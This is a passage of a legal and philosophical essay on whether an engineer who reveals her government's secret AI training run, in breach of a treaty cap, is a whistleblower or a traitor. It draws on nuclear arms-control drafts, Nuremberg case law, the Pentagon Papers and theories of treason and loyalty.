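No one could arrest, prosecute or try a person for giving the Agency or a national authority information about a known or suspected violation. If a court or ministry at home ruled against her, she could appeal to the Agency, whose decision would be final. If she were in danger, she could claim asylum in any other member state. Insiders have often taken part in what they report, so under the draft someone who confesses a violation before the Agency learns of it elsewhere may escape punishment. Each state would have to pass laws protecting people who report, and to make sure that relevant staff, such as weapons engineers, are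 taught the convention's obligations as part of their training, including their duty to report violations by their own institution.

The drafters put the words "in good faith" in square brackets, which usually means that negotiators still have to settle the text. Without those words, the immunity would also cover someone who reported out of spite or for money. The power to pay informants is in brackets too. The summary of the draft in *Supporting Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2015) mentions protection for citizens who report but not their obligation to do so, which makes the scheme sound much milder than it is.

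### The Rotblat clause and the 2017 ban treaty

Governments had a chance to adopt a version of the idea in 2017, when about 130 states negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Mian, Patton and Glaser, 2017) urged them to include a "Rotblat clause", which would have required national laws obliging all citizens to report possible prohibited activities and protecting those who did. Mian, Patton and Glaser thought such reports would be especially useful for exposing weapons research. A UN working group that prepared for the talks had already listed citizen reporting among possible verification measures.

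The negotiators did not agree to the clause. The Princeton workshop report, *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, records this but gives no reason, so any explanation has to be inferred from the circumstances.

According to Burroughs (2017), in *Key Issues in Negotiations for a Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*, the conference had only from 15 June to 7 July to settle the text, working from a draft of 22 May. States also disagreed about verification in general. Mian and colleagues report that some wanted the treaty to include measures for eliminating existing stockpiles, while others preferred to wait for later talks with the nuclear-armed states. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes a related dispute over whether to write a short prohibition or a full elimination treaty, and warns that fewer countries could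 sign if the list of banned activities were longer.

The most plausible reason is that the clause would have applied to the wrong countries. *The New Treaty* (2017), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the nine nuclear-armed states and most of their allies boycotted the talks. Of the 130 states that took part, 123 already had comprehensive inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each would have had to rewrite its secrecy laws, mainly to help expose nuclear weapons, which it did not have.

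The conference adopted the treaty on 7 July by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining (Sanders-Zakre, *Banning the Bomb*, 2017). Article 5 requires each party to prevent prohibited activities by people under its jurisdiction, including through criminal penalties. States thus accepted the penalties Bohn proposed for violations but not those for hiding them.

A Rotblat clause would not have helped Mordechai Vanunu, whom Mian and colleagues call the most famous person to have exposed a nuclear weapons programme. He said at his trial that he had acted to make Israel acknowledge its programme and open it to inspection. But Israel has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the 2017 treaty. Vanunu could appeal to conscience or the interests of humanity, but he could not claim to be carrying out a commitment his country had made.

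### Whistleblower clauses in the draft AI treaties

Draft AI treaties keep the idea of protecting people who report breaches, but they largely drop the duty to report. The earlier of the two main drafts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), obliges states to report suspected non-compliance under Article VIII. The article also requires "civilian artificial intelligence developers" to share evidence of it, but does not define a developer. If the word means a company, an engineer has no duty of her own. If it includes individuals, she has a duty only if she works in a civilian laboratory, and a government that wanted to hide a training run might well use a military one.

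Each state only "undertakes to establish appropriate protections" for whistleblowers. It would decide for itself what is appropriate, and the clause does not mention prosecution, secrecy laws or asylum. Article I defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the state where the dangerous practice takes place or to "a trusted international agency". The treaty does not create such an agency, since Article VI only commits the parties to negotiate about one. Until those negotiations succeeded, or the parties recognised an existing body, the engineer could qualify only by reporting to the state that was hiding the run.

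Article X of Scher and colleagues' draft offers much more. It covers employees, contractors, public officials and others who "in good faith" provide "credible information" about actual, attempted or planned violations, as well as relatives and associates who help them. The parties must prevent retaliation, which expressly includes criminal proceedings, imprisonment and restrictions on movement. Non-disclosure agreements that limit such reports are void. Other states offer asylum and travel documents, and mistreating a whistleblower is a separate breach of the agreement. The article thus protects the engineer from her own government as well as her employer, but it does not require her to report violations.

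The article cancels contractual restrictions on disclosure but does not mention secrecy statutes, so her government could still argue that prosecuting her under an ordinary criminal law is not "retaliation". The reference to criminal proceedings makes this a poor reading, but the Model Convention rules it out altogether by placing the duty to report above national security laws. The article's wording is also weaker than it could be. In Scher and colleagues' text, parties "prohibit and prevent" retaliation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, has an almost identical clause but uses "shall prohibit and prevent". Lawyers usually treat "shall" as the mark of a binding obligation, and its absence can suggest a political commitment.

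Article X goes further than Bohn, Clark and Sohn or Rotblat did in one respect. They all had an international authority in mind, whereas Article X protects a report to "the coalition or a Party". It would cover a Chinese engineer who took her evidence straight to the American government, or an American who took hers to Beijing. The Coalition Technical Body must also pass everything it receives to the United States and China, without filtering. That requirement is hard to reconcile with its promise to reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary.

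The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for asylum also raise a problem for the compliance argument. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year, with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. These laws show that asylum for people with secret knowledge is workable. But a country that takes in another's experts for its own benefit is treating them as defectors, and the engineer's supporters deny that she is one.

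Paying whistleblowers raises the same difficulty. Article X promises "incentives" but specifies no payment, and the commentary concedes that payments may look like rewards to citizens for defecting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines they help to collect and reported about $600 million in awards for 2023. That scheme raises few questions of loyalty because it pays Americans to report companies to their own government.

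*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and achievable in less than a year. This may be true of a secure reporting channel but not of immunity from secrecy laws, which in many countries would require an act of parliament.

### Cheating governments, unclear rules and false reports

A government willing to break the cap in secret will probably also break its promise not to prosecute the person who reveals it. This is a serious objection to relying on the clause, but it does not show that the engineer has betrayed anyone. If the government punishes her for a report the treaty allows, it breaks the treaty again.

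The clause may also help before anyone uses it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that an international programme would make cheating less attractive by raising the chance of discovery. Bohn's rule on publicity also gives the other parties an early test. Hidden training runs are hard to see, but the parties can check whether a state has passed the law protecting people who report them, and a refusal to pass it would be a warning.

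Rotblat knew that most people expected citizen's reporting to fail in dictatorships, and he took Saddam Hussein's Iraq as his example. He argued that if nearly every other state had joined the treaty, Iraq could either refuse and face sanctions as a presumed violator, or join and accept monitoring offices on its territory. A few genuine reports would then be enough to start an investigation. The weakness of this reply is that Iraq had already ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was violating it outside the places that inspectors normally visited. A monitoring office is also of little use to someone the police will arrest on the way there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses how to stop the inspected state from detecting or blocking such visits. Reporting clauses would therefore probably expose more violations in open societies than in closed ones, so a democratic government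 could reasonably hesitate to ratify.

Scher and colleagues' draft requires the Executive Council's consensus to inspect a suspected site, so on a plain reading the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own laboratory. The rival would still have the engineer's report. The draft makes an attack a last resort and has the Council review it, but the rival could still attack without any neutral inspector having seen the site. The veto is a problem for the compliance argument, which assumes that a report starts a legal procedure to determine whether the treaty has been broken. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft avoids the veto by requiring only a majority of a fifteen-member council.

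An honest insider may also misunderstand the rules. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP but sets a lower limit of 10^23 for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would therefore be illegal for an old model but lawful for a new one, provided the state had reported it and the treaty body had not objected. In an emergency, the head of the treaty body could also change the thresholds immediately for up to thirty days. The research bans are vaguer. Scher and colleagues' version covers work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and competent researchers could easily disagree about which work would do so.

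Defenders of citizen reporting can reply that the engineer does not have to decide whether a violation occurred. She reports a suspicion and the treaty body investigates, which is why the Model Convention protects reports of suspected violations. The parties could also limit what a mistaken report gives away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that they agree in advance on the limits of protected whistleblowing. A person could describe the suspected violation and say where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code. If the engineer were wrong, her country would undergo an unnecessary inspection and might reveal that a lawful secret project existed, but it would keep the project's contents secret. Those are real harms, though a state that ratified such a clause would have accepted them knowingly.

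False reports worried Rotblat more. He feared that trivial claims and hoaxes could overwhelm the system or cause international crises, and that a government planning to cheat might send them deliberately to discredit the system. Scher and colleagues' draft is vulnerable to a version of this tactic because it allows at most twenty challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the Council changes the limit. If planted reports used up the quota, a genuine report might come too late to prompt an inspection that year.

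Rotblat proposed ignoring anonymous reports, checking each informant's good faith and punishing deliberate lies. Ignoring anonymous reports would exclude many of the people the system most needs, since an insider under a vindictive government has the best reason to stay anonymous. Scher and colleagues therefore allow anonymous reports. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* observes that a programme has to attract tips as well as process them, and here the two aims conflict. They also conflict over rewards, which Rotblat thought might encourage false reports. Szilard's refund works only if the treaty body can find the informant and she still has the money.

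Reports are easier to screen by their content. If the engineer says that 4,000 H100s ran for two weeks at a particular site, inspectors can compare this with the register of chips and the site's electricity use. There are also few possible witnesses. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. A treaty body could plausibly check whether a tip came from someone in a position to know. But her government could use the same small numbers to identify her. The Model Convention would add to this risk, since its secretariat would try to resolve doubts with the accused state before taking them to the council. That would clear up many mistakes, but it would also warn the government that someone had talked.

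### Ratification with and without a reporting clause

If the treaty has no reporting clause, ratification makes the training run a breach of the country's commitment but does not authorise the engineer to tell anyone abroad. She could then best claim to be carrying out the law by reporting the run to a domestic authority that can stop it. To justify going to the treaty body or a foreign government, she would need another ground, such as a duty to humanity.

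In a dualist country, a court could still convict her if parliament had never enacted the clause, although the conviction would breach the treaty. In a monist country, the outcome would depend heavily on the clause's wording. A judge could apply "Persons shall report" directly, because it addresses individuals and leaves nothing for the legislature to add. Miotti's promise of "appropriate protections" is too vague to apply this way. Scher and colleagues' clause falls between the two, because it is detailed about what governments must prevent but is addressed to governments, not individuals.

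Once the legislature has enacted such a clause, the compliance view is correct as a matter of law. A good-faith report to the treaty body would be no crime, and a charge of treason should fail unless the engineer went beyond what the clause covered, for example by copying the model. Under either of the AI drafts, she would normally be allowed but not required to report, so people who thought her disloyal could still say that she had chosen to inform on her country. That would be harder to say if its own law had required her to report.

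## The case for a duty above the government: Nuremberg, the Pentagon Papers and higher loyalty

If no reporting clause has been enacted, the engineer's defenders need an argument that does not depend on the treaty's status in domestic law. They could appeal to a duty under international law, or to her loyalty to the country and its constitution against the officials who hid the training run. Both arguments claim a higher loyalty, one that overrides obedience to the government of the day. Courts have often heard the argument from international law, mostly from anti-war protesters, and have usually rejected it. Daniel Ellsberg, the best-known advocate of the argument from the constitution, went free without a court ruling on it.

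### The Nuremberg judgment and Principles

The idea that international law can override a citizen's duty to obey comes mainly from the trial of the leading Nazis at Nuremberg. Defence lawyers argued that international law binds states, not individuals, and that officials are not personally responsible for acts of state. The International Military Tribunal, which the four main Allied powers had set up, rejected both arguments in its judgment of 1 October 1946. The judges wrote that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities", so courts could enforce that law only by punishing the people responsible. They added that "individuals have international duties which transcend the national obligations of obedience" that a state imposes. PHDN, a French website on the history of Nazism and Holocaust denial, hosts the text of the judgment.

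The UN General Assembly affirmed the principles behind the judgment that December. According to the United Nations' *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law*, the Assembly meant to approve the general legal concepts the judges had used. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, later wrote them down as seven rules, usually called the Nuremberg Principles, in its *Principles of International Law Recognized in the Charter of the Nürnberg Tribunal* (1950). The Commission sent them to the Assembly without recommending any action.

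Under Principle IV, an order from a government or a superior does not relieve a person of responsibility "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The Tribunal's charter had let judges treat orders as a reason for a lighter sentence, but the commission left this out because it thought each court should decide. If the engineer's superiors ordered her to commit an international crime, the order would not excuse her. The chance to resign would probably show that she had a choice.

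What she has discovered is much harder to classify as an international crime. Principle VI lists crimes against peace, war crimes, and crimes against humanity such as extermination and enslavement, but not training a model above an agreed cap. It mentions treaties only in connection with war, counting the planning or waging of a war that violates a treaty as a crime against peace.

The Tribunal acquitted Hjalmar Schacht, who had organised the finance for Hitler's rearmament as head of the central bank and economics minister. That rearmament went far beyond anything the Reichswehr had hidden in the 1920s. In a passage reproduced at PHDN, the judges held that "rearmament of itself is not criminal under the Charter", and that prosecutors had to prove he had rearmed Germany as part of a plan for aggressive war. Schacht said he had wanted only a strong and independent country, and had tried to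 slow the programme once he discovered its purpose. The secret air units that Ossietzky's magazine exposed breached Versailles, but by this test they were probably not an international crime. The same would be true of the engineer's training run, unless she had evidence that her government wanted the model for an attack on another state.

Even when there is an international crime, the Nuremberg Principles forbid people only to commit it or be accomplices, and do not require someone who learns of it to tell anyone. An engineer who refused to work on the run and quietly resigned would have done everything the Principles require. Some activists read Nuremberg more broadly. The London Nuclear Warfare Tribunal's *Individual Responsibility and Nuclear Weapons*, produced by an unofficial panel with no legal authority, finds an "affirmative duty" to dissociate oneself from illegal nuclear policies,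 but a person can do that without disclosing them.

A later American tribunal at Nuremberg came closer to deriving a personal duty from ratification. Defence counsel had again argued that international obligations do not apply to individuals. The judges replied that Germany's ratification of the Hague and Geneva Conventions had "bound each one of her subjects" to follow them, which is hard to reconcile with the Reichsgericht's view that only states can keep or break a treaty. However, the conventions regulate conduct such as the treatment of prisoners, and a single soldier can follow or break those rules. A single engineer can observe a limit on her state's training runs only by refusing to help exceed it. The tribunal was also concerned with observing the conventions, and did not mention informing the other parties in this passage.

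Governments could bring the engineer within the Nuremberg rules by making it an international crime to exceed the cap, as they did with genocide in 1948. She would then have a duty under international law not to take part, but no duty to report unless the treaty added one.

### Protesters who invoked Nuremberg

In 1968 Philip Berrigan, a Catholic priest, and three other men went on trial in Baltimore for damaging military draft records. They argued that they had acted to prevent their government's crimes, and they wanted experts to testify that the Vietnam War was illegal. In *United States v. Berrigan* (1968), Judge Northrop of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland refused to let the jury hear this. He doubted that the men had standing to challenge the war, because they had not been called up to fight in it. He also considered the war's legality a political question for Congress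 and the president, "even if the government's actions are contrary to valid treaties". A judge who followed this reasoning would probably stop the engineer from proving the breach to a jury, even though the treaty was ratified.

Northrop quoted another federal judge, Charles Wyzanski, who advised people of conscience to wait until they personally received an order to do wrong before resisting. Wyzanski's model was Thomas More, who did not rush to protest when Parliament required an oath recognising Henry VIII as head of the English Church, and resisted only when officials tried to make him swear it. On this advice, the engineer should refuse to sign a false declaration for the inspectors but should not go out of her way to stop the run, which would protect her conscience better than it would protect anyone the run might endanger.

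The Eleventh Circuit gave a more careful answer in *United States v. Montgomery* (1985). On Easter Sunday 1984, eight members of the anti-nuclear group Pershing Plowshares cut through the fence of a weapons plant in Orlando, Florida, hammered on missile launchers and components, and poured blood over them. They did about $23,000 of damage, and each received three years in prison followed by five years' probation. On appeal, they argued that international law had required them to obstruct an illegal nuclear policy because they would otherwise share responsibility for it.

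The judges noted that other federal courts had "uniformly rejected" this defence. They explained that German law or their superiors had required the Nuremberg defendants to take part in atrocities, such as sentencing dissidents to death or using slave labour, and that international law obliged them to refuse. American law had not required the protesters to do anything that was even arguably an international crime, so they could not use the doctrine to excuse an offence they had chosen to commit.

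This reasoning applies more readily to an insider than to a protester. The engineer works in the laboratory, and her superiors could order her to keep the run going or to mislead the inspectors. If the run were an international crime, she would be the kind of person the court thought the doctrine covered. Working for a private company would not exclude her, because the Nuremberg judges applied the same rules to German industrialists. In the trial of Friedrich Flick and his managers, which the Eleventh Circuit discussed, the tribunal excused defendants who had no real control over the use of slave labour, but not those who had sought a larger production quota that needed more slave workers.

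The doctrine would protect a refusal to take part more clearly than a disclosure. To cover a disclosure, her lawyers would have to argue that keeping quiet was a form of participation. This is plausible if her job includes preparing the declarations that inspectors receive, but much less so if she only came across the job records. Her lawyers could also cite the trial of the Nazi judges, in which the tribunal found that the defendants had not been justified in punishing people who tried to obstruct or escape Nazi programmes. That case implies that a state can act unlawfully by punishing someone who resists its crimes. But those programmes were the extermination and persecution of minorities, and a court would hesitate to extend the precedent to an arms limit.

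Protesters have often pleaded necessity too, claiming they broke the law to prevent a greater harm. In the Orlando case the plea failed because the defendants could have demonstrated lawfully or petitioned Congress, and because they could not reasonably expect their hammering to bring about disarmament. The engineer has a stronger argument on both points, since she cannot campaign against a secret training run without revealing it, and a report to inspectors might stop it. She would still have to explain why she had not gone to a domestic overseer.

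Juries seldom hear any of these arguments. Nuclear Resister's *U.S. Circuit Courts of Appeal Agree* (2018), published by supporters of imprisoned anti-nuclear activists, lists seven federal appeals courts that ruled between 1980 and 2005 that trial judges may exclude them, including one that said judges must. The activists suspect that juries would be more sympathetic. Duluth Reader's *Courts Hide Facts from Juries to Protect the Bomb* (2019) quotes the legal scholar Professor Lippman, who wrote that a "significant percentage" of the defendants allowed to plead necessity had won acquittals. He was drawing on his own experience of such trials, and judges may well have admitted the defence in the more sympathetic cases.

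Some lawyers think the courts have been wrong. Lawrence, in a note for the *UC Law Journal*, argues that American judges should apply the Nuremberg Principles because they are customary international law, meaning rules that bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them as law. He also discusses several cases in which judges did allow the defence. If a court accepted his argument, it would hear the engineer's defence, but she would still have to show that her case involved one of the crimes listed in Principle VI.

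The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered customary international law directly in *R v. Jones* (2006). In early 2003 twenty people had entered military bases, or planned to damage equipment there, to hinder the invasion of Iraq. They regarded the invasion as a crime of aggression, and English law lets people use reasonable force to prevent crime. Lord Bingham agreed that aggression was a crime under customary international law. But according to the International Crimes Database's summary, the Lords held that it was not a crime in English law without a statute. JURIST's *UK Law Lords reject Iraq anti-war protesters’ necessity defense* (2006) reports that Bingham thought only the people's representatives in Parliament could decide what counts as a crime. English judges have since refused permission to reopen the question, and the Law Gazette reports that they saw no prospect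 of the Supreme Court overturning the decision.

The prosecution in *Jones* did concede that some of the protesters could argue they had been preventing war crimes, because Parliament had made these crimes part of English law in 2001. Ratifying an AI treaty would not by itself make it a crime to exceed the cap. If Parliament had also made it an offence, a British engineer who exposed a breach could at least say that there was a crime to prevent. The analogy would still be imperfect, because the English rule permits force and she would have used none.

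Lord Bingham also described aggression as a leadership crime, which "minions and footsoldiers" cannot commit. This weakens the protesters' claim that they had to act to avoid guilt, and it would weaken a similar claim by a junior engineer. Another Law Lord, quoted in a document from the Judiciary of England and Wales (2018), wrote that such defences would "seldom if ever" have an arguable legal basis. He thought this consistent with Britain's traditional respect for conscientious civil disobedience, so a court can respect the engineer's motives and still convict her.

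### Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

Unlike the protesters, Daniel Ellsberg was an insider. He was a RAND Corporation analyst who had served in the Defense Department and worked on the department's classified history of American policy in Vietnam. The history, later known as the Pentagon Papers, ran to about 7,000 pages in 47 volumes and showed that successive governments had misled the public about the war. Ellsberg began secretly photocopying it in 1969 with help from a former colleague, Anthony Russo. He gave copies first to members of Congress and later to the *New York Times*, which started publishing in June 1971. He kept four volumes on diplomatic negotiations from the newspapers because he did not want to disrupt efforts to end the war.

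Ellsberg expected to spend the rest of his life in prison. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy, theft of government property and offences under the Espionage Act, but not with treason. The charges together carried up to 115 years.

In May 1973, before any verdict, the judge dismissed the charges against Ellsberg and Russo because of government misconduct, which included illegal wiretapping and a burglary of Ellsberg's psychiatrist's office by men working for the White House. Without that misconduct, Ellsberg might well have gone to prison. The case had also raised the Nuremberg defence, but the dismissal left important questions about international criminal law unresolved, as the international lawyer Richard Falk noted in *The Nuremberg Defense in the Pentagon Papers Case* (1974). The case therefore gives the engineer no precedent.

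Ellsberg later defended his actions by citing his oath. American officials and military officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, not to obey the president or keep secrets. He had signed secrecy agreements, but he did not think they could outweigh the oath. He believed he had broken the oath during the years when he knew officials were deceiving Congress and the public and said nothing, and had kept it by copying the papers. *Affidavit by Daniel Ellsberg for Plowshare Activists Being Allowed a Defense* describes how he took copies to Minneapolis in 1971, hoping to use them as evidence for eight young men on trial for destroying draft files. He wanted to show that the government was hiding its own lawbreaking and manipulating the democratic process.

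The oath argument explains how an official can disobey the government without being disloyal, but not what a loyal official should do. The Constitution also gives the president authority over foreign affairs and Congress the power to investigate, so a critic can reply that an official defends the Constitution by going to Congress and no further. Ellsberg did try Congress first. An Australian court later rejected a related argument from David McBride, a military lawyer who had leaked documents about the war in Afghanistan.

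Ratification would make the argument much stronger. Article VI of the US Constitution includes treaties in "the supreme Law of the Land", so an American official could say that the AI treaty was part of what she had sworn to defend. The president and two-thirds of the Senate would have approved the cap, while a few officials would have ordered the run in secret. Ellsberg's documents revealed a long history of deception, which is harder to match to a single commitment the country had made.

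But Article VI does not specify who may reveal a breach. Judge Northrop also pointed out in *Berrigan* that Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, even if this violates international law. If Congress had done so, the engineer would be upholding a commitment that her country still owed to other states but had lawfully abandoned in domestic law. And if she worked for a private laboratory, she would probably have signed only confidentiality agreements and sworn no oath.

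### Fabre's defence of informational treason

The oath argument depends on one country's constitution. The philosopher Cécile Fabre asks more generally whether it can be morally right to betray one's country's secrets. She focuses on what she calls informational treason, the unauthorised disclosure of official secrets to a foreign power. She leaves aside people who publish secrets to the world, such as Ellsberg and Snowden, and thinks their acts are in some respects easier to justify. Their governments found out at about the same time as everyone else, while a spy gives one foreign state an advantage that the spy's own country cannot counter.

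Fabre thinks that a traitor must be a genuine member of a political community, not just a holder of its passport. Members know that they belong to the community, and it does not routinely violate their fundamental rights. She therefore counts Oleg Gordievsky, the KGB officer who worked for British intelligence, as a traitor, though a justified one. She doubts that the word fits a black American in segregated Mississippi who comes across state secrets and passes them to the Soviet embassy. The engineer, a well-paid specialist with full civil rights, would easily meet Fabre's conditions for membership.

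Treason in this sense is wrong unless there is a good reason for it. Fabre gives three grounds for this presumption. A traitor may betray the trust that fellow citizens place in those who hold secrets. She may break a promise, or a shared understanding, to keep the secrets. She may also undermine institutions that she benefits from and other people depend on. The presumption is stronger for officials than for ordinary citizens. It is weaker under an unjust regime but does not disappear.

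Serious violations of fundamental rights can override it. Fabre compares the insider to a man who learns that his business partner is planning to assault an innocent person. The man does not owe his partner silence, and a promise of loyalty would not change this, because nobody can validly promise to help violate other people's rights. But the insider must have good evidence of the wrong and good reason to think the recipient will use the information properly. Gordievsky could reasonably trust Britain with what he knew, but Kim Philby, who spied on Britain for Moscow, had no such reason to trust the Soviet Union. Disclosure may also be wrong if it endangers others, for instance if the regime would send the insider's family to a labour camp.

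Fabre thinks disclosure is sometimes a duty, much as a person on a beach has a duty to try to save a drowning child. A weapons official who withholds information that would prevent a grave wrong becomes an accomplice to it. She accepts that a high risk of execution, torture or long imprisonment is normally too much to ask. But people who share responsibility for the wrong must accept more risk to stop it. If the engineer designed the secret run, she has to risk more than a colleague who discovered it by accident.

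This theory is hard to apply to the engineer, mainly because an undeclared training run may not violate anyone's fundamental rights. Fabre argues only from such violations and leaves open whether lesser wrongs could justify treason. The engineer would have to show that the run puts people in serious danger. MIRI's researchers fear human extinction, but developers have already trained larger models without a catastrophe, so a sceptic could reasonably say that this run breaks a rule but threatens nobody.

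A state that ratifies a treaty to prevent a catastrophe has officially accepted that the danger is serious enough to justify the limit, so it cannot easily dismiss her fear as eccentric. But ratification is only evidence that the danger is serious, because governments sometimes join treaties for diplomatic reasons, and the negotiators may have set the cap well below the dangerous level to leave a margin for error. Fabre's test depends more on what the model can do than on how far the run exceeded the limit.

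The theory also implies, awkwardly, that an unauthorised report to an AI treaty body would be treason, though perhaps justified. Fabre imagines an official who passes his country's secrets to NATO without permission. Because NATO has no citizens of its own, he is still a traitor to his country, even if he was right to do it. An AI treaty body would have no citizens either. Fabre contrasts this case with that of an official seconded to the European Union's defence agency, who is also an EU citizen. If everyone understands that he answers to the agency on joint exercises, he does not commit treason by reporting to it. If the engineer's own country adopted a reporting clause, her report would be authorised and so would not be treason.

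### Compatriots and mankind

Fabre assumes that borders make no difference to people's fundamental rights. Many people think they nevertheless owe more to their compatriots than to foreigners, and that they owe their country loyalty simply because it is theirs, not as repayment for the benefits it provides. Fabre replies that loyalty to institutions can be a commitment not to undermine them when they treat people well. This may be enough for her theory, but it leaves out much of what patriots value.

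In his 1984 lecture *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, Alasdair MacIntyre defended the patriot's view, arguing that people learn morality as members of a particular community and that a patriot has to place some loyalty to the nation beyond criticism. That loyalty is to the nation as a project that continues over generations, not to the government, so a patriot may oppose the people in power for the nation's sake. MacIntyre's example was Adam von Trott, a German diplomat whom the Nazis executed in 1944. Trott had tried to remove Hitler from within instead of working for Germany's defeat.

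A patriot of this kind could approve of the engineer going to a national overseer, and perhaps to the press, but would find it very hard to excuse a report to a rival that might attack the laboratory. He would treat ratification as evidence of what the nation had chosen to become only if it had chosen freely, so he would not count Germany's ratification of the Treaty of Versailles.

Rotblat wanted to extend patriotism beyond the nation. He observed that people already have loyalties to family, profession and nation, and argued that the larger group takes precedence because it can give its members more security. He concluded that because nuclear weapons threaten everyone, people now also need a loyalty to mankind. He thought scientists would find this easiest, because their methods and ethics are the same everywhere. He also noticed that codes against telling tales benefit bullies by keeping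 their victims quiet. This is a good reason to be suspicious when officials with something to hide appeal to loyalty.

Rotblat's argument is less convincing when it puts loyalty to mankind above loyalty to the nation. Nations claim their citizens' loyalty partly because their police and armies protect those citizens, and mankind has neither. A person can also claim to serve mankind while serving another government. Rotblat named the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, Vanunu and the Rosenbergs as people punished for putting humanitarian needs above national law. Sakharov criticised his government openly and Vanunu spoke to a newspaper, but Julius Rosenberg supplied secrets to the Soviet Union, which had military interests of its own.

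A treaty makes loyalty to mankind more definite, because the parties have agreed on what their common safety requires. That agreement is a better guide for the engineer than her own opinion of what humanity needs. But it represents only the states that joined, and some of them may want her information for their own purposes.

### The objection that the decision is not hers

Even someone who accepts a higher loyalty may doubt that a single employee should act on it. The philosopher David Estlund argues that people can have a duty to carry out even some unjust orders if a fair democratic procedure produced them, because any such procedure will sometimes produce honest mistakes. If that duty extended to state secrets, an official in a democracy could not rightly reveal a wrong that her superiors had decided to keep secret. Fabre, who doubts that Estlund would go so far, replies that foreign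 policy seldom meets his standard of fair democratic procedure. In Britain, France and India, for example, governments can go to war without a legislative vote.

The engineer can reply more directly that if the legislature approved the cap and a few officials secretly ordered the run, the democratic procedure supports the cap. The messages she has also show that her superiors are deliberately deceiving the inspectors, so the breach is not an honest mistake. Estlund's argument gives her little reason to obey an order to conceal it. She would still need a separate argument for telling a foreign body, because she can refuse an order to deceive without telling anyone.

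Youngjae Lee, a legal scholar, raises an objection that is harder to answer by pointing to ratification. He argues that a state can protect its people only if it alone controls the use of force and the resources on which its security depends. He calls it "foreign relations vigilantism" when citizens give secrets to a foreign government or publish them, because they take over a power that belongs to the state. Fabre thinks this argument goes too far, because it implies that the French citizens who joined the Allies against the Vichy regime also acted wrongly. Lee could answer that his argument concerns reasonably just states, such as the United States, and that the law should punish treason there even when it is morally permissible.

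Lee's objection has less force against the engineer than against someone who dislikes her government's foreign policy. The engineer is not inventing a policy, because her country has already decided that the cap should apply, but it has not decided how to respond to a breach. Ministers might prefer to shut the run down before telling the other parties, or to use it in negotiations with a rival they suspect of cheating. By choosing when to report and to whom, she makes part of that decision for them, and her fellow citizens may bear the consequences. A legislature can share the decision with her by enacting a reporting clause. If it only ratifies the cap, the decision legally stays with the government that hid the run.

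## Whether a breach of a treaty can be a protected secret

Lee and the Reichsgericht both treat a hidden treaty breach as a secret that belongs to the government, but legal systems disagree about this. A lawyer advising the engineer would need to know whether the ratified treaty is part of domestic law, whether it binds individuals or only the authorities, whether illegality removes a secret's legal protection, and whether someone who discloses a protected secret has a defence.

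Legal limits on what a state may keep secret do not always come with lighter penalties for disclosure. Russia makes treaties part of its law and forbids officials to classify their own lawbreaking, yet its treason article carries very harsh penalties. British courts do not enforce a treaty until Parliament enacts it, and British law treats secrets that conceal illegal conduct like any others, but the maximum sentence under the main statute on leaks is two years.

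### Germany's exception for illegal secrets

Germany has the rule that comes closest to the engineer's case. Section 93(1) of the *Criminal Code* (1998) defines state secrets as facts, objects or knowledge that only a limited number of people can obtain, and that the state must hide from a foreign power to avoid a risk of serious harm to its external security. Section 93(2) excludes from this definition violations of the "free democratic basic order", the core principles of the German constitution, and violations of an agreed arms limitation that Germany is hiding from its treaty partners.

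The Bundestag, the German parliament, added the exception in June 1968. Brockhaus (2023), in *Geheimnisschutz und Transparenz*, traces the part on arms limitations mainly to the Weimar trials and notes that lawyers call it the "Ossietzky paragraph". He concludes that a court applying it could not convict Ossietzky, Kreiser, Küster or Jacob of treason. He also cites the criminal lawyer Hans-Heinrich Jescheck, who thought other legal systems had nothing similar.

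The exception removes such breaches from the definition of a state secret, so a prosecution for publishing one fails before anyone weighs harms and benefits. *Schriftlicher Bericht des Sonderausschusses für die Strafrechtsreform*, by Arndt, Diemer-Nicolaus and colleagues, is the report of the committee that drafted the reform and gives the legislature's reasons. A majority wanted public discussion of such violations to be lawful whatever the publisher's motive. An engineer who went to the newspapers out of spite would have the same protection as one who acted from conscience.

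The committee narrowed the idea of a state secret in other ways that would have mattered in the 1920s. It removed purely diplomatic secrets, partly so that judges would not have to decide political questions. An article that the Foreign Office feared might spoil negotiations with France would now reveal a state secret only if it also endangered Germany's external security. The committee also required courts to decide for themselves whether information needed protection, rather than treat official classification as decisive. Heinrich (2017), in *Die Staatsschutzdelikte im Lichte des Medienstrafrechts*, says that classification remains strong evidence that it did.

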